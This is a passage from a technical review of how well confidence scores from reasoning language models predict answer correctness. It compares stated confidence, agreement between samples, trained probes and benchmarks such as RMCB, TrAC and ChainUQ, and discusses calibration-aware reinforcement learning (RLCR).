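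The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on maths questions from China's university entrance examination and on CLadder, a set of causal reasoning questions. On the maths questions with Qwen3-8B, the method's ECE was 3.6%, compared with 14.0% for the average token probability and 12.2% for self-consistency. The method had the lowest ECE in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The exception was CLadder with Gemma3-12B, where its ECE was 11.0%, compared with 10.1% for the older attention-based method that Li and colleagues examined.

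Mao and Venkat did not compare their score with length and did not report AUROC. They measured ECE and the negative log-likelihood of the outcomes, which, like the Brier score, mixes calibration with discrimination. The results show that the scores match average accuracy well, but not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The self-consistency baseline is also hard to interpret because the paper states that all tests used a temperature of zero, and at that setting repeated samples would be nearly identical.

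### NeuralConf

All the scores so far use a fixed rule to reduce a trace to one number. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to learn the rule from data. It takes the sequence of DeepConf token confidences for up to the last 2,048 tokens of a trace, without the question, the text or the answer, and outputs a score for whether the final answer is correct. For each of the benchmarks GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, the team sampled 128 traces per question for 1,200 questions. They kept all traces for a question in the same split, so the test questions were new to the network.

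NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length tested, from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048, and it generally improved as it received more of the trace. When it received only a 64-token window, windows near the end of the trace were the most informative. On ReClor, a harder multiple-choice test of logical reading, both scores were only modestly above chance with a 1.5B model, but NeuralConf did much better with a 7B model. Using NeuralConf to weight votes brought gains of less than one percentage point.

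Liu and colleagues compared NeuralConf with majority voting and DeepConf's scores, but not with trace length, which the network may be able to infer from its input. Traces shorter than 2,048 tokens fit into the input whole, with padding in front. The padding does not enter the network's final summary directly, but the network can still detect where a short trace begins. Part of the improvement with longer inputs could come from this cue.

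One analysis avoids the padding problem by using only traces with at least 2,048 tokens. Among these traces, the network's internal representation separated correct from incorrect ones more clearly than the raw confidence values. This is some evidence for a pattern beyond the visible start of a trace, but the analysis mixes questions of different difficulty, and confidence near the end of a trace may still vary with its total length.

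NeuralConf's main experiments used the same 1.5B model as Mallappa's audit, in which trace length matched or beat every hand-designed confidence score on GSM8K and on problems from MATH. A fair test of NeuralConf would also score its traces by token count and compare the two rankings among traces for the same question.

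## Comparisons of stated confidence with agreement between samples

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. It needs only one trace and usually adds few tokens to the answer, whereas agreement between samples needs at least two full traces. Researchers have compared the two scores directly, and they disagree about whether long reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate.

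### How researchers obtain stated confidence

In most studies, the model states its confidence in the same response as its answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, told each model to finish with one line for its answer and one for a confidence from 1 to 100. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, prompted the model to solve the problem, then reason about its confidence, then choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Some models skipped the reasoning about confidence, so the team inserted an opening phrase to start it. Another approach is to give the finished trace to a new session and ask how likely the answer is to be right.

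The model writes its confidence after the trace, so the text of the trace affects the number. This can help if the model has explored alternatives in the trace. Yoon and colleagues stopped one trace at many points and asked the model for an answer and a confidence each time. It always gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes". Its confidence fell when it brought up Pericles as an alternative, then rose to its highest level after it had rejected him and checked further details.

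A trace can also support a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The model had no direct knowledge of the event, inferred 1961 from rough biographical dates, and stated a confidence of 75%. The correct year was 1969. In a second session, the model was told to look for flaws in this reasoning and lowered the confidence to 20%. Such second passes improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

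Models also use only a small part of the confidence scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths problem from three small models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. Rewarding one of the models for calibrated confidence lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC.

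The wording of the request has a modest effect. Del and colleagues compared three instructions, each given either to the model that solved the problem or to a second pass that read the trace. AUROC ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 in mathematics, from 0.720 to 0.772 in other technical subjects and from 0.680 to 0.718 in the humanities. The weakest method in all three areas was a second pass that rated the hedging and self-correction in the trace. In another of the three instructions, they asked the model to base its confidence on the soundness of the reasoning, but they still graded the score against answer correctness, so the test does not show whether it detects invalid reasoning.

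### Combining the two scores

Del and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model) on 17 tasks. Three covered mathematics (GSM8K, AIME and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro). Eight covered science, engineering and other technical subjects (STEM), including GPQA Diamond. The other six, grouped as humanities, included law, history and business.

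For K samples with answers a_i and stated confidences c_i, let â be the most common answer, with ties broken at random, and let n be the number of samples that gave it. The averaged stated confidence (VC) uses only those n samples:

$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a} c_i$$

The agreement score (SC) is the winner's share of the vote, and the combined score (SCVC) is a weighted average of the two, with λ = 0.5 in the main tests:

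$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{n}{K}, \qquad \mathrm{SCVC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{SC} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{VC}$$

Suppose two samples both give 21 as the greatest common divisor, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Then VC is 0.85, SC is 1 and SCVC is 0.925. If the second sample had given 3 instead and the random tie-break had chosen 21, VC would be 0.9, SC 0.5 and SCVC 0.7.

The team generated ten samples per question. To estimate performance with K samples, they repeatedly drew K of the ten without replacement, computed each score for every question, and calculated AUROC across the questions. They averaged the results over tasks and models, then over draws.

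| Score | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two samples had a higher average AUROC in every subject group than either score alone had with eight. Its average AUROC exceeded that of stated confidence averaged over the same two samples by 0.108 in mathematics and by about 0.045 in the other two groups.

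How the combined score is calculated helps explain this result. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many questions tied. Agreement's AUROC of 0.706 in mathematics means that the two samples disagreed 41 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was wrong than when it was right. With equal weights, any agreeing pair with an average confidence above 0.5 scores more than 0.75, while a disagreeing pair can score at most 0.75. Since models rarely state a confidence below 0.5, the combined score in effect sorts questions by agreement first and uses stated confidence to break ties. The combined score's AUROC dropped only when the weight λ was close to 0 or 1.

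AIME has only 60 questions but counts for a third of each mathematics average, and it departs from the usual pattern. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.664 on AIME, compared with 0.826 for agreement between two samples and 0.895 for the combined score. Stated confidence was weak for gpt-oss-20b (0.576) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.563) but strong for the DeepSeek model (0.853). Part of the weakness came from the prompt, because a simpler request for confidence did substantially better on AIME.

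These AIME figures are also very noisy because gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of the questions right, so its AUROC depends on two or three wrong answers per draw. The reported intervals cover variation between samples but not the choice of questions, so they understate the uncertainty. Without AIME, the mathematics averages are 0.737 for one stated confidence, 0.647 for agreement between two samples and 0.816 for the combination. The combination's gain over a single stated confidence falls from 0.129 to 0.079, close to the 0.064 in the other two groups.

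Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This holds on average, but agreement scored higher at eight samples on four of the 17 tasks: AIME, law, physics and engineering. The margins in physics and engineering were below 0.01. In law, agreement reached 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594.

The team also compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b by plotting AUROC against the number of tokens. On mathematics, physics and psychology questions, agreement between samples was markedly worse at separating correct from wrong answers with long reasoning than with short reasoning for the same number of tokens, while stated confidence still worked well. Short traces allow many more samples for the same number of tokens, so the difference reflects the number of samples as well as any tendency of reasoning to produce the same wrong answer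 repeatedly. When Althoubi used eight samples in both modes, long reasoning had a much smaller disadvantage.

These comparisons omit trace length, although Devic and colleagues found that it ranked answers about as well as stated confidence did. Stated confidence may partly reflect length, since *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to express higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. Adding length to agreement might therefore give a similar gain without asking the model for its confidence.

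Del and colleagues' results compare scores between questions, because each draw gives one score per question. They therefore do not show whether stated confidence can pick the better of two traces for the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an extreme example of the difference, in which a score has an AUROC of 0.9 across two questions but only 0.5, equivalent to chance, within each.

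### Whether reasoning improves calibration

Two studies of stated confidence in reasoning models seem to reach opposite conclusions.

| | Yoon and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open-weight reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini |
| Comparison | Reasoning models and non-reasoning models from the same families | Low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini |
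| Questions | TriviaQA, NonambigQA, SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, StrategyQA, GPQA, SimpleQA |
| Measures | ECE, Brier score, AUROC | ECE and the largest calibration error in any bin |
| Main finding | Reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 settings | Models grew more confident in their wrong answers as effort increased |

Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons at length is better calibrated than one that does not, while Mei and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model improves when it reasons for longer. Calibration also did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of the trace.

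Mei and colleagues' averages are also more favourable to reasoning than their main finding suggests. Averaged across the five benchmarks, higher reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. Extra reasoning can make a model more confident in a guess without supplying the fact it never learned.

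This pattern is hard to interpret because ECE changes with accuracy even when confidence stays the same. Mei and colleagues found that accuracy and ECE correlated at about −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, each across five benchmarks.

Zeng and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B helps separate the two effects, because the second model was built on the same base and fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model. The first number in each cell is for Qwen2.5 and the second for the reasoning model.

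| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.7%, 65.7% | 0.752, 0.240 | 0.695, 0.813 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.4%, 62.6% | 0.411, 0.217 | 0.603, 0.798 |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2%, 48.1% | 0.446, 0.352 | 0.644, 0.659 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 42.7%, 73.3% | 0.472, 0.152 | 0.556, 0.777 |
| SimpleQA | 5.3%, 7.3% | 0.623, 0.702 | 0.615, 0.611 |
| FreshQA | 35.2%, 36.3% | 0.438, 0.483 | 0.732, 0.769 |

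If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On AIME, this gives an average confidence of about 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and 0.90 for the reasoning model. Average confidence hardly changed, so the large drop in ECE came almost entirely from higher accuracy. The rise in AUROC on three of the four reasoning benchmarks is better evidence than the drop in ECE that confidence became more informative.

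Further reinforcement learning had a different effect. Skywork-32B, which starts from the same reasoning model, had a lower AIME accuracy of 51.3%, but its stated confidence matched its success rate better, with ECE falling to 0.183. Its AUROC also rose to 0.928.

On the two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and FreshQA, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse. One reason is that the reasoning model almost stopped declining to answer. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered across the two sets, while the reasoning model left only 76. Zeng and colleagues computed ECE on attempted questions only, so the reasoning model's ECE covers many questions that Qwen2.5 skipped. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 also declined less often than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, but it was better calibrated on both sets.

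Yoon and colleagues tested the same two 32-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA and got the opposite result. ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042 while accuracy stayed near 72%. The difference must come from the questions or the procedure, and the most likely cause is the difficulty of the questions. The reasoning model rarely stated a confidence below 0.55. This adds little error on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but guarantees a large error on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time. The extra step of reasoning about confidence probably matters less, since removing it raised ECE on TriviaQA only to 0.063.

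Higher accuracy cannot explain all of Yoon and colleagues' results. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, was less accurate on NonambigQA than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% compared with 64%), but it had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC (0.721 compared with 0.643). Adding three examples of long reasoning to the prompt also raised the non-reasoning model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.631 to 0.796. When the team used GPT-4.1 to remove the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734.

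The study's main tables give identical figures on every benchmark for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning on. This looks like a copying error and needs checking. It affects the study's only comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests why stated confidence might rise without a rise in accuracy. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later step, which the first prompt did not mention, it saw its answer and trace again and chose either to give the answer to a user or to reply "I don't know". Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, the earlier confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median AUROC difference (choice minus correctness) of 0.16. The median difference for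 the probability of the answer token was −0.03 in the seven combinations where that probability was available.

This gap could arise even if stated confidence reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some confidence cut-off, its confidence predicts its choices very well, even though right and wrong answers can have the same confidence. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probability could account for. In non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model would answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). The test is less convincing for reasoning models because the trace has usually settled the answer before the answer tokens are generated, which makes their probability a poor measure of the evidence.

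If stated confidence partly measures how firmly a model has settled on an answer, longer reasoning could raise that confidence for both right and wrong answers. That would fit the SimpleQA results, but Kumaran did not vary the length of reasoning. The gap was about as large in non-reasoning models, so reasoning does not seem to create or remove it.

### The guessing ceiling

Answer format also affects these comparisons. Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models outperformed the non-reasoning models on every measure in all but three settings. Those three were all multiple-choice, and in each the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. It usually stated 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When that answer was missing, it picked the nearest option and stated 85%. AUROC rose because the options exposed the error, even though the model had not detected it through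 its own reasoning.

Lucky guesses, by contrast, lower AUROC. Althoubi's limit on AUROC, used earlier to interpret Gemma-3-12B's weak agreement score, also applies to stated confidence. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. With four options and an accuracy of 0.386, Gemma-3-12B would know 181 answers out of 1,000 and guess on the other 819, getting about 205 right and 614 wrong. An ideal score ranks all 181 known answers above the 614 wrong ones, but it cannot separate lucky guesses from wrong ones, so the 205 lucky guesses count as ranked correctly in only half of their comparisons. The highest possible AUROC is therefore (181 + 205/2)/386, or 0.735. In general, the limit is 1 − g/2, where g is the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses.

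The same accuracy gives very different limits in other formats:

| Format, at an accuracy of 0.386 | Lucky share of correct answers | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 53% | 0.735 |
| Ten options | 18% | 0.912 |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.70 would be close to perfect in the first row and mediocre in the last. The limit also changes with accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models on a single test. In Zeng and colleagues' GPQA results, accuracy rises from 39.4% to 62.6%, which raises the limit from 0.744 to 0.900. Part of the AUROC gain, from 0.603 to 0.798, could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses. The rest is a real improvement, because the AUROC rose from 42% to 74% of the distance between chance and the limit.

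Guessing does not explain every low score. The models in Del and colleagues' study averaged 47% on the ten-option law questions, where guessing limits the score to about 0.94, yet one stated-confidence score was only 0.574.

The formula gives an approximate limit rather than a strict bound, because models do not always either know the answer or guess among all the options. Althoubi points out that partial knowledge lowers the limit. If a model could always rule out two of four options but then had to guess, it would be right half the time and no score could do better than 0.5, whereas the formula gives 0.833. Firm misconceptions raise the limit. Suppose the model with 0.386 accuracy gave a fixed wrong answer to half of the questions it did not know and guessed on the others. An ideal score could rank the fixed errors last, which would raise the limit from 0.735 to about 0.95. Since models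 often repeat one wrong answer across samples, the true limit on a multiple-choice test may be well above the formula's value.

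## Benchmarks of estimators trained on labelled traces

A trained estimator learns from thousands of past traces, each marked correct or incorrect, which features correlate with a correct answer. Stated confidence and agreement don't require labelled examples.

### How a trained estimator works

To build an estimator, a developer runs the reasoning model on questions with known answers, grades each final answer and keeps the traces. The next step turns each trace into a list of numbers, φ. Many methods first split the trace into chunks, so that the classifier can follow how the reasoning changes. The numbers can come from the model's internal activations, from statistics of its token probabilities (the input to NeuralConf), or from a text encoder, a separate language model that converts a passage into numbers. The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

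$$s = \sigma(w^\top \phi + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the intercept b to make the average cross-entropy as small as possible. For a trace with score s and label z, the cross-entropy is

$$-\bigl[z \log s + (1-z)\log(1-s)\bigr]$$

The log loss is 2.30 when a wrong answer gets a score of 0.9, and 0.92 when it gets a score of 0.6. Larger neural networks can replace the weighted sum, but they learn from the same labels. Training the estimator does not change the reasoning model.

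The labels determine what the score measures. If z records only whether the final answer is right, the classifier will use anything that predicts a right answer, including an easy question, a short trace or a familiar topic.

Estimators can also be trained on step labels, as process reward models are. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2025) used worked solutions to GSM8K problems. GPT-4o wrote a false version of a step, and the researchers recorded a Llama model's activations for both versions. They then trained one probe on each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. Probes on the best heads distinguished true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy. But the true steps came from the dataset and the false ones from GPT-4o, so the probes may have detected a difference in style. A reasoning model's own mistakes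 could also be quite different from the ones GPT-4o wrote.

### The chunk probe

Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a probe for long traces called PHSV ("probing hidden states for self-verification"). As Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe it, the method splits a trace into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer. Suppose a model is looking for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It miscopies a number and gets 3, starts again and gets 21, then checks its work and gets 21 again. The three chunks have the labels 0 (wrong), 1 (correct) and 1. A small neural network learns to predict these labels from the model's hidden state for each chunk.

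On a new trace, the probe scores the chunks in order and stops at the first score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and scores of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.60, the trace gets 0.85. If no score is above the threshold, the trace gets the score of its last chunk.

This rule suits a program that ends generation early and returns the answer from the second chunk. It is riskier for scoring a finished trace, because the model may later replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the third chunk had ended in 7, the trace would still get a score of 0.85 even though its final answer was wrong.

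### The RMCB benchmark

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared this probe with other estimators in RMCB, a benchmark they released in January 2026 with 347,496 traces from six open-weight reasoning models. The training set has 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The test set has 51,951 questions from six different datasets, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning, so an estimator has to work on kinds of question it has not seen.

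The table shows averages over the six test datasets and six models. AUROC was computed within each dataset, so an estimator can't raise its score by assigning higher confidence to easier datasets.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder (ETTIN) | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| Text encoder with chunk structure (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |
| Graph network on activations, chunks linked in order | 0.659 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
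| Graph network on activations, richer links | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Simple sequence model on activations | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| Classifier on token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| Chunk probe (PHSV) | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |

Even the best AUROC is low. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Stated confidence scores worse than that, and the chunk probe scores no better.

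No method was best on both AUROC and ECE, but the averages give little support to Khanmohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that there is a persistent trade-off between the two. ETTIN-HGA, which adds a layer that represents the order and grouping of the chunks, had the best ECE and came within 0.002 of the best AUROC. That gap means very little, because the AUROC of each text encoder varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between models. Their other conclusion is better supported. Complicated networks that used the activations did hardly better than simple ones, which suggests that the information in the chunk activations limits performance.

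The text encoders' 0.033 advantage over the token-probability classifier is hard to interpret, because an encoder that reads the whole trace can pick up the topic, the difficulty of the question and the length of the text as well as signs of faulty reasoning. The main results do not include a method that only counts tokens, so the benchmark does not show how much of the 0.672 comes from length.

The generation settings also limit what RMCB can show about long traces. Each output could have at most 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the 32,768 that Althoubi allowed. A trace that reaches the limit usually has no final answer and, unless a filter removes it, probably counts as wrong. An estimator could then raise its AUROC by recognising unfinished text. The traces that do finish are shorter and tend to belong to easier questions.

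The team set the temperature to zero, so each model wrote one trace per question. This makes the results reproducible, but it rules out comparing two traces from the same model for the same question, and users who sample at a higher temperature will get different traces. Always choosing the most likely token can also make a model repeat itself in a loop. The team removed about 6.5% of outputs, mainly because they were empty or repetitive. This removed about 15% of the test traces for the smallest model, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, but only 2% for QwQ-32B.

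RMCB leaves out self-consistency on grounds of cost, so the benchmark cannot show whether any trained estimator beats a vote.

### Asking again after the trace

*TrAC* compares a model's original answer with a second answer generated from the same trace. After the model finishes its trace and answer, the method goes back to the end of the trace, adds the words "The final answer is" and has the same model complete the sentence in at most 16 tokens. If the trace firmly supports the original answer, the second answer should match it.

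One example in the paper is the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. The trace correctly reaches x − 2 = 8 and then x = 10, but the model returns 8, copying the intermediate value. The token probabilities may look normal because 8 appears in the trace. When the model is asked again, it returns 10, and the mismatch between the two answers reveals the error.

A logistic regression combines five features of the second answer with 27 features of the original output. The five are whether the second answer matches the first and four measures of how probable its tokens were. The 27 include the average log-probability and entropy in each of eight successive stretches of the text, so the classifier can use changes over the trace.

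The tests covered six reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. Latency is the time per question relative to generating a single trace, measured with Qwen3-8B.

| Score | Full traces | Latency | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 1 | 1.00 | 0.672 |
| Features of the original output only | 1 | 1.00 | 0.789 |
| Features of the second answer only | 1 | 1.02 | 0.834 |
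| TrAC, both groups of features | 1 | 1.02 | 0.894 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 2.39 | 0.878 |
| TrAC combined with self-consistency | 8 | 2.41 | 0.916 |

The gain over mean log-probability is large, and the gain over self-consistency is small but statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.022. Most of the gain over self-consistency comes from GSM8K, OlympiadBench and AIME, and self-consistency was slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks. A server can generate eight traces in parallel, so they take only 2.39 times as long as one, but they require about eight times as many tokens, so the saving in compute is larger than the saving in time.

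TrAC learns from graded answers and self-consistency does not, but this difference alone does not appear to explain the result. A classifier trained on the same labels, using statistics of the eight votes and the features of the original output, reached only 0.871. TrAC also performed well on benchmarks it had not been trained on, averaging 0.897 when trained on four of the five and tested on the remaining one.

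The second answer is especially useful when all eight samples agree, because the vote share is then the same for every question and can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Of 7,485 such cases, 243 had wrong answers, and the features of the second answer separated these from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.839.

Control tests show that the signal depends only partly on the trace. Asking for the second answer with the original trace gave an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.734 without a trace and 0.681 with a shuffled one. Much of the signal therefore comes from the question, as expected when every trace in the comparison answers a different problem.

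Some of TrAC's success may come from detecting unfinished traces. The second answer matched the first in 87.6% of correct traces but in only 24.7% of incorrect ones, which is surprisingly low if most incorrect traces had settled on an answer. Accuracy was also low for these models. Qwen3-8B solved 79% of MATH-500 problems, whereas Althoubi's reasoning models solved about 95% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. A tighter limit would explain both observations, since a trace that stops mid-calculation supports no particular answer. This is at most a partial explanation, however, because adding the second-answer signal to log-probability, entropy and length still raised average AUROC from 0.844 to 0.903 on four of the mathematics benchmarks.

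The method did worse outside mathematics. On graduate-level science questions and a date-reasoning task, the features of the second answer averaged 0.685, compared with 0.791 for self-consistency. A direct comparison with RMCB's 0.672 is therefore unfair to RMCB, because most of its questions are outside mathematics.

### Checking the steps against the conclusion

A second answer can reveal a conflict between a trace and its answer, but not a false step that the model still relies on. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to look for such steps. The method first computes a raw confidence from the hidden states, giving extra weight to the conclusion's tokens. A judge, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, then marks each step as supported or unsupported. The judge receives the question, any source passages, the steps and the conclusion, but not the reference answer.

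A second classifier uses the judge's marks, along with token probabilities and other statistics, to produce a revised score. The final confidence mixes the two:

$$\tilde{s} = \alpha_b\, s_{\text{revised}} + (1-\alpha_b)\, s_{\text{raw}}$$

The method learns a weight α_b from labelled examples for each bin of the revised score. A last step maps the mixture onto observed success rates. One question asked whom a person with leadership ability can lead, and the model answered "leadership" with a raw confidence of 0.65. The judge rejected the last two of four steps, and the final confidence fell to 0.10.

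The table compares AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best earlier probe differs from one dataset to the next.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Best earlier probe | ChainUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.469 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| MuSiQue | 0.535 | 0.624 | 0.625 |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.726 | 0.751 |
| bAbI | 0.405 | 0.644 | 0.658 |

ChainUQ clearly beats likelihood but is only slightly better than other trained probes. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with self-consistency. They tested ordinary chat models that wrote one to eight short steps, so the results provide little evidence of how ChainUQ would perform on traces of thousands of tokens.

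The judge's marks had a much larger effect on calibration, at least on some datasets. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.020 with the best standard recalibration to 0.011, and the Brier score fell from 0.157 to 0.049. Recalibration alone cannot explain the drop in Brier score, because the standard method already searches for the best order-preserving mapping of the scores, so the improvement must come from new information in the second stage.

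Some of that information may be circular, because on three of the four datasets the same judge marked the steps and decided whether the final answer was correct. If the judge misreads a passage, both decisions can be wrong in the same way, and predicting the judge's mistake improves the estimator's score. On StrategyQA, where a program checks yes-or-no answers, the Brier score fell only from 0.111 to 0.109. All four chat models in the study showed their smallest relative improvement on this dataset. The pattern could instead be explained by the small number of StrategyQA questions, only 160, available for fitting the second stage.

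ChainUQ needs one trace, but it also requires running a judge three times the size of the Llama model. The published timings, about 7 milliseconds for the first stage and 5 for the second, appear to exclude the judge's run.

### Transfer between models

To test whether an estimator can be trained once and reused on new models, Althoubi fitted the six-signal classifier on one model family and applied it to another. In five of the six transfers, AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 for classifiers applied to the family they were trained on. The exception was a classifier trained on Gemma-3 and applied to Qwen3, with an AUROC of 0.728.

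Calibration was much less reliable. A classifier fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. A cut-off chosen for one family could therefore accept far too many or too few answers from another.

A classifier can still rank traces well when its calibration fails, because the ranking does not depend on the intercept b. If a new model is less accurate, so that b should be 2 lower, the old classifier scores every trace too high but keeps them in the same order. It gives 0.88 where the right score is 0.50, and 0.95 where it is 0.73.

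*TrAC* reports a similar failure for a procedure that picks a cut-off to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The procedure worked on familiar data but failed on new domains. The remedy is to collect labelled traces from the new model or task, and even a small number may help considerably. The second-answer features reached an AUROC of 0.736 with 1% of the training labels and 0.796 with all of them.

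### Overconfidence from correctness-only rewards

Another approach is to train the reasoning model itself to state its confidence more accurately. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer receives 0 whether the model was confident or hesitant.

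In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. For some questions, they removed the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
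| Correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

Correctness-only training lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The trained model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate of 0.37, and its AUROC is 0.50, as expected of a model that always states 100% confidence. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

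Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar change in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Its average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during correctness-only training. They argue that this follows from the objective, because without a term that rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct trace. But a model that splits its probability between two correct traces also gets the full reward, so the argument shows only that correctness-only training does nothing to prevent overconfidence, not that overconfidence is inevitable. Zeng and colleagues' results for Skywork-32B, whose stated confidence became more informative after further reinforcement learning, also count against a general rule.

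### RLCR

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR, has the model write a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward z of 1 or 0:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals its true chance of success p, and this maximum is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. If p = 0.7, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40.

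Not every scoring rule has both properties. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right that reported 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

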